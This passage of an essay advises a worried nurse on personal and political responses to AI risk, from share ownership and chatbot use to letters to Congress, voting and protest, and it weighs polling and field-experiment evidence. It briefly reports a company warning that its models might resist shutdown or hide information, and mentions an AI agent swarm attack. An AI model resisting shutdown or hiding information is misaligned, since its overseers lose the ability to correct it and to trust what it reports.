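Owning shares can also teach people something. Before Israel's 2015 election, Saumitra Jha and Moses Shayo gave randomly chosen Israelis a small amount of money to invest in shares. They became four to six percentage points more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace talks. Jha and Shayo think this was because the investors had learned how much the conflict cost the economy. But share prices would give the nurse a one-sided view of AI, because they reflect profits much better than they reflect the risk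 of extinction.

Larger shareholdings are more worrying. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* recounts that when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, employees who owned valuable shares in the company helped to force his return. They may also have thought that the board was wrong, and outsiders can't tell how much the shares mattered. Companies therefore have good reason not to leave safety decisions entirely to people whose fortunes depend on the outcome.

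### Giving the gains away

A shareholder who feels uneasy could donate her profits. Goodin argued in 2013 that people may have to give up what they gained from a historical wrong even when nobody can work out whom to compensate. The economist Brigitte Roth Tran suggested that a charity might deliberately invest in companies it objects to. If an oil company does well when pollution gets worse, an environmental charity that owns its shares has more money when the need is greatest.

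The same plan for AI has a timing problem, because the shares might soar only when it is too late to spend the money on safety. It would also defeat the nurse's purpose in buying them, which was to support her household if AI took her job. She can't both donate the $60,000 gain and live on it. If she plans to donate, she should decide how much before the price rises. Promising the money in advance would also reduce the temptation to play down the danger.

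### The case for using AI

A nurse who uses a chatbot learns where it fails. She may notice that it writes a clear letter to a patient's family but invents a drug interaction, and she can then warn her colleagues and tell her hospital which tasks it shouldn't be used for. If she refused to use it, she would have less to contribute when the hospital wrote its rules on chatbots.

Using AI products also helps the public understand what it is voting about, though it can mislead people, as Hoel found with GPT-4. The nurse would have learned nothing about the swarm that attacked Hugging Face from writing discharge letters with a chatbot.

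If the chatbot saves her ten minutes on each of three shifts a week, she gains 24 hours over 48 weeks. At about $33 an hour, that time is worth $800, more than three times the price of a subscription. If she could leave work that much earlier, she would have 24 more free hours a year on top of her current 156, and she could spend some of them pressing for safer AI.

Using AI while campaigning against the way companies build it isn't necessarily hypocritical, just as someone who wants safer cars can still drive. An opinion writer for Common Dreams urges people to say no to ever more powerful machines and has looked for an old laptop without AI features, yet she uses AI for research. She objects to a race towards superintelligence but would welcome specialised tools, such as one that helped radiologists read X-rays.

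The nurse may also doubt that the companies are doing wrong. If Kaplan is right about extinction, selling a chatbot doesn't endanger anyone in the way she fears. Someone who takes the danger seriously might still think careful developers should lead so that reckless ones don't. WGCU reports that Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they worried it wasn't on a path to develop AI safely. Critics can answer that the new company gave OpenAI another rival to race against.

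Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus that its models might try to "resist shutdown" or hide information, Reuters reported in September. An investor who reads this and buys anyway has accepted a risk to her savings, but she can't accept a risk to other people's lives for them. So if the nurse believes the companies are recklessly risking other people's lives, she has a reason not to buy new shares from them, even though her refusal would hardly affect them. She has much less reason to sell her index fund or stop using the chatbot on her ward.

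## Political and social action and the evidence that it works

Cancelling a subscription or selling shares puts very little pressure on AI companies, so the nurse may do better to work through her colleagues, her representatives and her vote. 80,000 Hours argues for this in a list of actions from 25 November 2026. It says that most people already want AI developed more carefully but care more about other things, and that politicians fear voters mainly on the issues voters care about most. It argues that if AI became one of the country's top two or three priorities, the American government could easily stop the race to superintelligence, because the work needs tens of billions of dollars' worth of machines, which come from a handful of factories and sit in enormous buildings at known locations. If this is right, the nurse needs to help make AI a higher priority for people who already want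 it developed more carefully.

### What people want and how much they care

Pollsters keep finding the majority that 80,000 Hours describes. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports that 63% held this view in February, while 16% weren't sure and 2% thought progress was too slow. YouGov (2026) found 71% in early May. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* reports 64% in an October poll by AP-NORC, a joint project of the Associated Press and a research centre at the University of Chicago. Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) reports similar views among Australians.

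80,000 Hours also says that opinion is shifting rapidly, but these figures show little sign of it. About as many Americans thought AI was moving too fast in October as in February, although the Hugging Face attack happened in between. But people may have grown more worried without changing their answer, and the pollsters didn't all ask the question in the same way.

How much concern about AI a poll finds depends heavily on the question. People can call an issue urgent without giving any other issue lower priority, and Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports very high urgency among 1,002 registered voters. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), AI ranked 11th of 16 issues, just behind abortion and gun policy. In an AP-NORC question about the next Congress, reported in National Herald's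 *US midterm voters want Congress to tackle costs, Iran war*, twice as many voters gave high priority to the cost of living as to AI laws. Gallup's *Consumption Habits* (2026) let 1,200 adults name whatever came to mind instead of choosing from a list.

| What the pollster asked | Answer |
|---|---|
| How urgent is it for the federal government to address AI regulation? (Fox News, May) | 77% extremely or very urgent |
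| How important is AI to your vote? (Pew, October) | 44% very important |
| Should new AI laws be a high priority for the next Congress? (AP-NORC, October) | About 40% yes |
| What is the most important problem facing the country? (Gallup, July) | Under 0.5% named computers or technology |

The Gallup figure makes AI look more neglected than it is. Gallup finished interviewing on 19 July, too early for the attack to have had much effect. Its question was also open-ended, and few people name any particular policy when they can give any answer. Only 4% named healthcare, although 68% of voters in Pew's October poll called it very important to their vote. Still, 80,000 Hours is right that concern about AI is widespread but fairly shallow.

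Rob Wiblin, who wrote the 80,000 Hours list, guesses in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that AI was the fourth or fifth biggest reason for the voters' backlash in November's midterm elections. Pew's ranking from the month before offers little support for his guess. Pew did find that 61% of voters disliked leaders who supported building data centres nearby, while 8% liked them, but people can object to data centres for reasons other than AI, such as noise or electricity bills.

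People also disagree about what to do. In December 2025, Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* found that 28% of voters thought the industry itself should oversee AI, while 26% chose state governments and 24% chose Congress. In May, voters split 51% to 49% on whether America should coordinate its rules with other countries. So even if AI became a top priority, voters might not demand the treaty that many campaigners want.

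### Talking to people she knows

Conversation is the least demanding thing the nurse can do, since ten minutes in the break room uses none of her free time. *How can average people contribute to AI safety* distinguishes people with great influence over AI, worried people with little influence, and the majority, who know little about the subject and can't affect it much. The nurse is in the second group, and she meets people from the third on every shift. *Take Action* is a guide from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to be able to shut down dangerous AI projects. The guide's main request to most readers is to start conversations.

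No good experiment has measured what happens when someone talks to friends about AI, but experiments on other subjects suggest that the effects of a conversation can last and can spread to other people. David Nickerson (2008) had canvassers in Denver and Minneapolis urge one person in two-voter households to vote, and about 60% of the effect on that person passed to the other. David Broockman and Joshua Kalla (2016) found that conversations of about ten minutes with voters in Miami reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months.

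Those canvassers were trained and asked people about their own experiences instead of lecturing them. Ordinary political persuasion is much less effective. Kalla and Broockman pooled 49 field experiments in 2018 and found that campaign contact had no effect, on average, on whom people chose in general elections. The nurse is therefore more likely to interest a colleague in a subject he has hardly thought about than to change his party.

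Ordinary people can also correct mistaken beliefs about what others think. In 2022 Gregg Sparkman and colleagues reported that Americans estimated support for major climate policies at 37–43%, when it was actually 66–80%. If people underestimate worry about AI in the same way, hearing that most Americans are worried may make those who share the worry more willing to speak. 80,000 Hours suspects that someone is paying for automated accounts that make the public seem more enthusiastic about AI online than it is, though it admits it doesn't know who is responsible. It wants ordinary people to reply with their real views.

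MIRI advises people to ask what others believe and not to try to win every argument. That is good advice for talking with coworkers in the break room, who are likely to avoid her if she gives a frightening speech. Conversation also fails if she talks only to the friend who already agrees with her.

### Contacting representatives

The nurse can write to her two senators, her House representative and her state legislators. ControlAI's *How You Can Help* offers a tool for contacting lawmakers that takes one to three minutes, and PauseAI's *Take action* calls emails to politicians "completely overpowered". But 80,000 Hours thinks form letters count for much less than personal ones, so using the quick tool may be close to worthless. Writing her own letter would take half an hour or more.

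80,000 Hours cites surveys in which over 90% of congressional staff say that a visit or a personal email from a constituent would help sway an undecided member. The Congressional Management Foundation, a nonprofit that advises congressional offices, published similar figures in 2017, 94% for visits and 92% for individual emails. Those percentages include staff who expected only "some" influence. Staff also have a reason to say that their office listens, and they can't easily know how the member would have voted without hearing from the constituent. A 2019 study by Alexander Hertel-Fernandez, Matto Mildenberger and Leah Stokes found that senior staff often badly misjudged what their constituents wanted, which is a reason both to distrust the surveys and to write to Congress.

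Experiments are better evidence because researchers choose at random which legislators hear from constituents. Daniel Bergan (2009) found that an email campaign in New Hampshire for a bill on smoke-free workplaces had a substantial effect on votes. Bergan and Richard Cole (2015) arranged for constituents to telephone some Michigan legislators, but not others, about an anti-bullying bill. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill.

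If each legislator in Michigan received 30 calls, each call had, on average, a 1 in 250 chance of changing one vote, which is very good for a few minutes' work. The nurse shouldn't expect as much from a call about AI, because a member of Congress represents many more people than a state legislator does, and one vote seldom decides a bill. AI is also a subject on which a president has taken a strong position and an industry has raised a fortune for elections, which wasn't true of smoking at work or school bullying.

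Later results are less encouraging. "The Limits of Lobbying", by Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, reports four field experiments on lobbying in two state legislatures, which found no clear effect. State legislatures are small, so such experiments can miss a modest effect or exaggerate one by chance. Contact from constituents probably works sometimes, particularly on quiet bills with undecided members, but the 12-point figure is too uncertain to rely on.

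Writing to legislators might work partly because they don't know what their voters think. In 2008 Daniel Butler and David Nickerson gave half the members of New Mexico's House the results of a poll from their own districts about a spending proposal. Those members were more likely than the others to vote as their constituents wished. A letter is much weaker evidence than a poll, but 80,000 Hours says that offices hear from almost nobody on most issues and may take one personal letter as a sign that other people are worried too.

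Chatbots have made letters easier to fake. Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent about 32,000 emails to some 7,000 state legislators. Students wrote some of the emails and an early language model wrote others, and the legislators replied to the model's emails almost as often as to the students'. If an office can't tell who wrote an email, it has less reason to treat it as a sign of real concern. Calls and visits are harder to fake, and 80,000 Hours expects them to stand out more as automated messages become more common.

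The nurse should give her address, explain in her own words what worries her, make one specific request and ask for a reply. If she fears extinction, 80,000 Hours advises her to say so directly, because her senator's office may otherwise file her letter with general complaints about AI. She can also describe something the senator's staff haven't seen, such as a hospital chatbot inventing a drug interaction. The letter will probably fail if the senator has already promised to vote the other way, or if her request is as vague as "do something about AI".

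### Voting on the issue

Voting takes about an hour. The nurse's chance of deciding an election is tiny, but politicians also try to guess why people voted as they did, and they may change their positions to win or keep those voters. A ballot doesn't record her reasons, though, so if she votes for a Democrat because of AI, the winner may conclude that she was angry about prices.

She can partly solve this by emailing both candidates before the election to say that AI will affect her vote. Her vote may matter more in a primary, because fewer people take part and the candidates usually agree about most other things. But AI is one issue among many, and it would be unreasonable to choose a candidate she thinks is wrong about hospitals, wages and war because of one sensible remark about AI.

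### Donating

Donating money would save the nurse time, but her opponents are well funded. Leading the Future, a network of political committees supported by AI executives and investors, has reported raising more than $75 million, according to Transformer. That is more than 750,000 times a $100 gift. Kalla and Broockman's pooled analysis of 49 experiments also suggests that much campaign spending in general elections changes few votes.

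Small donations can still be useful where large ones aren't allowed. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*, a September post for readers who want to help with AI safety, says that rich funders already pay for most of the obvious projects. Some partisan organisations, and especially candidates, can't take certain kinds of institutional money, so they need small donors.

Donations may also buy attention. In an experiment that Kalla and Broockman published in 2016, a political group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. When the group disclosed that the attendees were donors, they met a member of Congress or a senior aide three to four times as often. This advantage is unfair to people who can't give, and the experiment doesn't show that the meetings changed any votes. Before donating, the nurse should find out what the candidate has promised to do about AI, and she should give only what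 her household won't miss.

### Joining a group or a protest

A group takes more time, perhaps two hours a month for meetings, but it can tell her when a bill is close to a vote, which she would struggle to find out alone. Choosing a group takes some care. Astral Codex Ten reports that PauseAI's global and American organisations have split acrimoniously. It sides with the global one and also recommends a smaller group, StopTheRace. The nurse could go to one meeting before she promises anything.

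The best evidence that protests work comes from a study of the Tea Party rallies held across the United States on 15 April 2009. The Tea Party was a conservative movement against taxes and government spending. Andreas Madestam and colleagues (2013) compared places where it rained that day with places that had been equally likely to get rain but stayed dry. Rain keeps people at home whatever their politics, so the rallies probably caused later differences between those places.

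Where the weather was good, the movement grew stronger and Republicans won more votes in the 2010 election. Representatives from those districts also voted more conservatively in Congress. Madestam and colleagues estimated that each extra protester led to more than one extra Republican vote, so the rallies did more than show how many conservatives already lived there.

The Tea Party had a big advantage over campaigners on AI: it wanted things that one party already favoured, so its supporters knew whom to vote for. The size of a protest also matters. In a 2017 study, Ruud Wouters and Stefaan Walgrave showed Belgian politicians different versions of a television report about a demonstration, and large, united crowds influenced them more. The March protest outside Anthropic's office may have shown the company mainly how small the movement was.

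MIRI has a way around this problem. According to Astral Codex Ten, it will hold a march on Washington only if 100,000 people pledge to come. The nurse can sign in a minute without risking marching alone, because she owes nothing unless 99,999 others sign. If the march goes ahead, travelling from Ohio would take a weekend, which is more than a month's worth of her free hours. The pledge could still fail if people sign without much thought and then stay at home.

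Whatever she joins should be peaceful, for the reasons that rule out attacks on developers.

### The nuclear freeze

The campaign most like the one on AI began in 1980, when the arms control researcher Randall Forsberg called on the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, building and deploying nuclear weapons. Like the AI campaign, it aimed to prevent a catastrophe that had not happened, and it asked two rival powers to stop together.

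The nuclear freeze movement drew about a million people to a rally in New York on 12 June 1982, and that November voters approved a freeze in eight of the nine states that held ballots on it. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in August 1982 and passed one by 278 to 149 in May 1983, but the Senate never agreed. In 1984 Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won 49 states against Walter Mondale, who supported it. Most voters had told pollsters that they wanted a freeze, but evidently many of them cared more about other things.

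Reagan then signed a treaty in 1987 that abolished a class of nuclear missiles. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives the peace movement much of the credit, noting that Reagan softened his language about nuclear war at the height of the protests. Others credit Mikhail Gorbachev, who became Soviet leader in 1985 and wanted to cut military spending. Both probably mattered, but we can't know what would have happened without the marches. For the nurse, this history suggests that a movement can fail to get the policy it asks for and still make a different agreement easier to reach, though this one took seven years and a new Soviet leader.

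### Extinction or jobs

If the nurse talks to a colleague or writes to a senator, she has to decide whether to mention extinction. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested which warnings Americans find most compelling. They wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, and surveyed 1,063 people on 20 and 21 October 2025. In each of 15 questions, respondents saw four messages chosen at random and picked the most and least compelling.

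Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by messages about children, which did consistently well regardless of wording. Messages about extinction scored lowest overall, coming last or second to last in most groups, though they ranked fourth among people aged 18 to 24. Trippenbach and colleagues think that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth, and pay most attention to dangers they can connect to their own lives.

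The test has a serious weakness, because it measured which messages people preferred, not whether they went on to sign a petition or call an office. The method also forces one message to come last, even if all 18 persuade people. In the focus groups, people cared deeply about the winning theme, jobs, but rarely connected the threat with politics because they thought it was up to them to retrain. A message about jobs may therefore encourage people to adapt on their own instead of writing to Congress.

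Nuclear war also seems to be a counterexample. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas, got many Americans talking about extinction or something close to it. Trippenbach and colleagues reply that people could picture nuclear war because they had seen Hiroshima and remembered bombed cities. If they are right, an AI attack that did visible damage could make talk of extinction more persuasive than it was in October 2025.

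Campaigners disagree about what to do with such findings. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that conversations about extinction among rich technologists won't bring hundreds of people to a protest, but conversations about jobs, surveillance and children will. John Sherman, formerly of the Center for AI Safety, worries mostly about extinction but thinks campaigners have to approach it through other issues, which he calls "side roads". The commentator Anton Leicht fears that a movement about everything would drop extinction, because the demands that draw a crowd don't necessarily make good policy. MIRI asks people to be candid even though the stakes are high.

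Leicht's worry is reasonable, since different fears call for different laws. A subsidy for retraining truck drivers would satisfy many people who fear for their jobs but do nothing to keep AI under human control. But some measures, such as requiring companies to report serious AI incidents, would be useful both to people worried about chatbots that harm children and to people worried about swarms of AI agents.

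The nurse can choose which of her real worries to raise first, just as she would explain an operation differently to a surgeon and a frightened patient. She would be manipulating people if she pretended to care about jobs to recruit them for a purpose she hid. A fair test is whether she would mind her colleague learning her main reason. She could talk about the hospital first, and then tell anyone who asks what worries her most.

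### What public pressure has met so far

Rodriguez's *It's still up to us in 2027* lists what campaigners count as gains. California now requires the largest AI companies to report publicly how they manage risks such as cyberattacks and bioweapons. Anthropic and OpenAI have begun letting independent evaluators see their work and test their models. Congress has several proposals to slow the most advanced AI and to ban AI research that machines carry out by themselves.

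California's reporting law, the access companies have given evaluators, and the proposals in Congress amount to less than they seem to. The governor signed the law in September 2025, before the events that alarmed the public, and it does more to make companies describe their precautions than to limit what they build. Companies gave the evaluators access voluntarily. Members of Congress risk little by proposing a bill, and most bills on any subject fail.

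Donald Trump has refused to slow AI down, arguing that doing so would give China an advantage. Wiblin thinks a strong AI bill might get the 60 votes needed to overcome a filibuster in the new Senate, where Democrats will have 56 seats. Overriding a veto would take 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, and Wiblin doubts campaigners can get them while public concern stays at its current level.

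He expects more from measures that already appeal to both parties. These might include making companies protect their models from theft, tightening controls on chip sales to China, protecting employees who report dangers, and requiring reports to Congress when something goes wrong. Congress could also attach AI provisions to defence or budget bills, which a president finds hard to veto. It could also make company staff answer questions under oath.

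It isn't clear how much of this the public caused. Wiblin says that the Hugging Face attack and Jacob Coxon's resignation did more than anything else to build support in Congress, and no letter-writer caused either. He guesses that overcoming Trump's opposition will take another event at least as shocking. Politicians may be willing to do far more after such an event, so he wants people to draft good laws in advance. The nurse can't draft a law, but if she had a short letter half written beforehand, it would reach her senator in the days after the event, when it was most likely to matter.

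### Whether campaigning could do harm

Someone who stays out of politics may fear that campaigners will turn AI into another fight between the parties. Polls already show some sign of a partisan split. YouGov found in late May that 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. By October, according to Scripps News, about three-quarters of Democrats and about half of Republicans thought so. Different pollsters produced these numbers, and Republicans may simply have been following Trump. Still, the numbers count against Wiblin's claim that the two parties' voters feel roughly the same.

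Democrats and Republicans are much less divided over AI than over the climate. In Pew's October poll, 54% of people backing Democratic candidates and 34% of those backing Republican ones called AI very important to their vote. That gap of 20 points compares with 51 for environmental and climate policy. The nurse can avoid adding to the division by writing to politicians of both parties and leaving her opinion of the president out of the letter. Wiblin names three Republican senators, Josh Hawley, John Kennedy and Marsha Blackburn, who have led efforts to act on AI.

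Regulation can also protect the companies it is supposed to restrain. If safety rules cost every developer $5 million a year, OpenAI would spend about 0.01% of its annualised revenue on them, while a start-up with sales of $10 million would spend half. The usual answer is to apply the rules only to the largest developers, as California did. But large firms help write the rules, and 80,000 Hours' *Archive* (2026) lists an article from November in which Wiblin blames Anthropic, OpenAI and Google for a "counterproductive" AI bill. So the nurse should check who supports a bill before she asks her senator to vote for it.

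The most serious objection is that slowing AI would delay its benefits. Suppose AI could save a million lives a year through new medicines, and a law delayed them by a year. The law would have to cut the risk of extinction by one in 8,000 to save as many people now alive, on average. Someone who shares the surveyed researchers' median estimate of 10% may well think a year of careful testing would do that. Someone who agrees with Kaplan will think the law would cause a million deaths with no benefit.

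Campaigners can reduce the delay to medicine by asking for limits only on the most powerful general systems, not on programs that read X-rays. They can't remove the delay entirely, because general systems may turn out to be the best at medicine. But the measures the nurse would write about, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, would hardly delay any medicine, so she can support them without being sure that AI should slow down.

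### The nurse's first ten hours of action

After ten hours of reading, the nurse could spend the next ten, a little over three weeks of her free time, on letters, conversations and meetings. The letters come first because the conversations and meetings go better once she has worked out what she wants. She could ask for mandatory incident reports, or for whichever similar measure is closest to a vote.

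| Task | Hours | Done when |
|---|---:|---|
| Write down what worries her and one thing she wants Congress to do | 1 | She can explain both in a minute |
| Find her representatives' positions and a bill that could still go either way | 1.5 | She has the bill's number, its stage and the names of those who support it |
| Write to both senators and her House member in her own words | 2 | She has sent three letters with her address and a request for a reply |
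| Telephone the three offices | 0.5 | A member of staff, or a machine, has recorded her request |
| Talk to three people, at least one of whom is likely to disagree | 1.5 | She can say what each of them thinks |
| Attend a town hall, union branch or campaign meeting | 2 | She has asked one question or offered one specific kind of help |
| Decide about the march pledge and a donation, and note the date of the next primary | 0.5 | She has said yes or no to each |
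| Answer any replies and prepare a short letter for the next serious incident | 1 | The draft is on her computer and a reminder is set for six months' time |

If she can't find a suitable bill in an hour and a half, she should ask for hearings instead, since Congress can hold those without the president's agreement. If her House member has already promised to support the measure, she can thank him in two lines and spend the remaining time on an undecided senator.

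She has finished her ten hours of work when she has done everything in the last column, even if all three offices send back the same standard reply. She can't judge the work by whether a law passes, because that depends on hundreds of other people, and she shouldn't judge it by how worried she still feels. She would have a reason to do more before the six months are up if a reply answered her question, a colleague brought the subject up again or a meeting needed a third volunteer. Otherwise, she can leave the subject alone until the reminder arrives.
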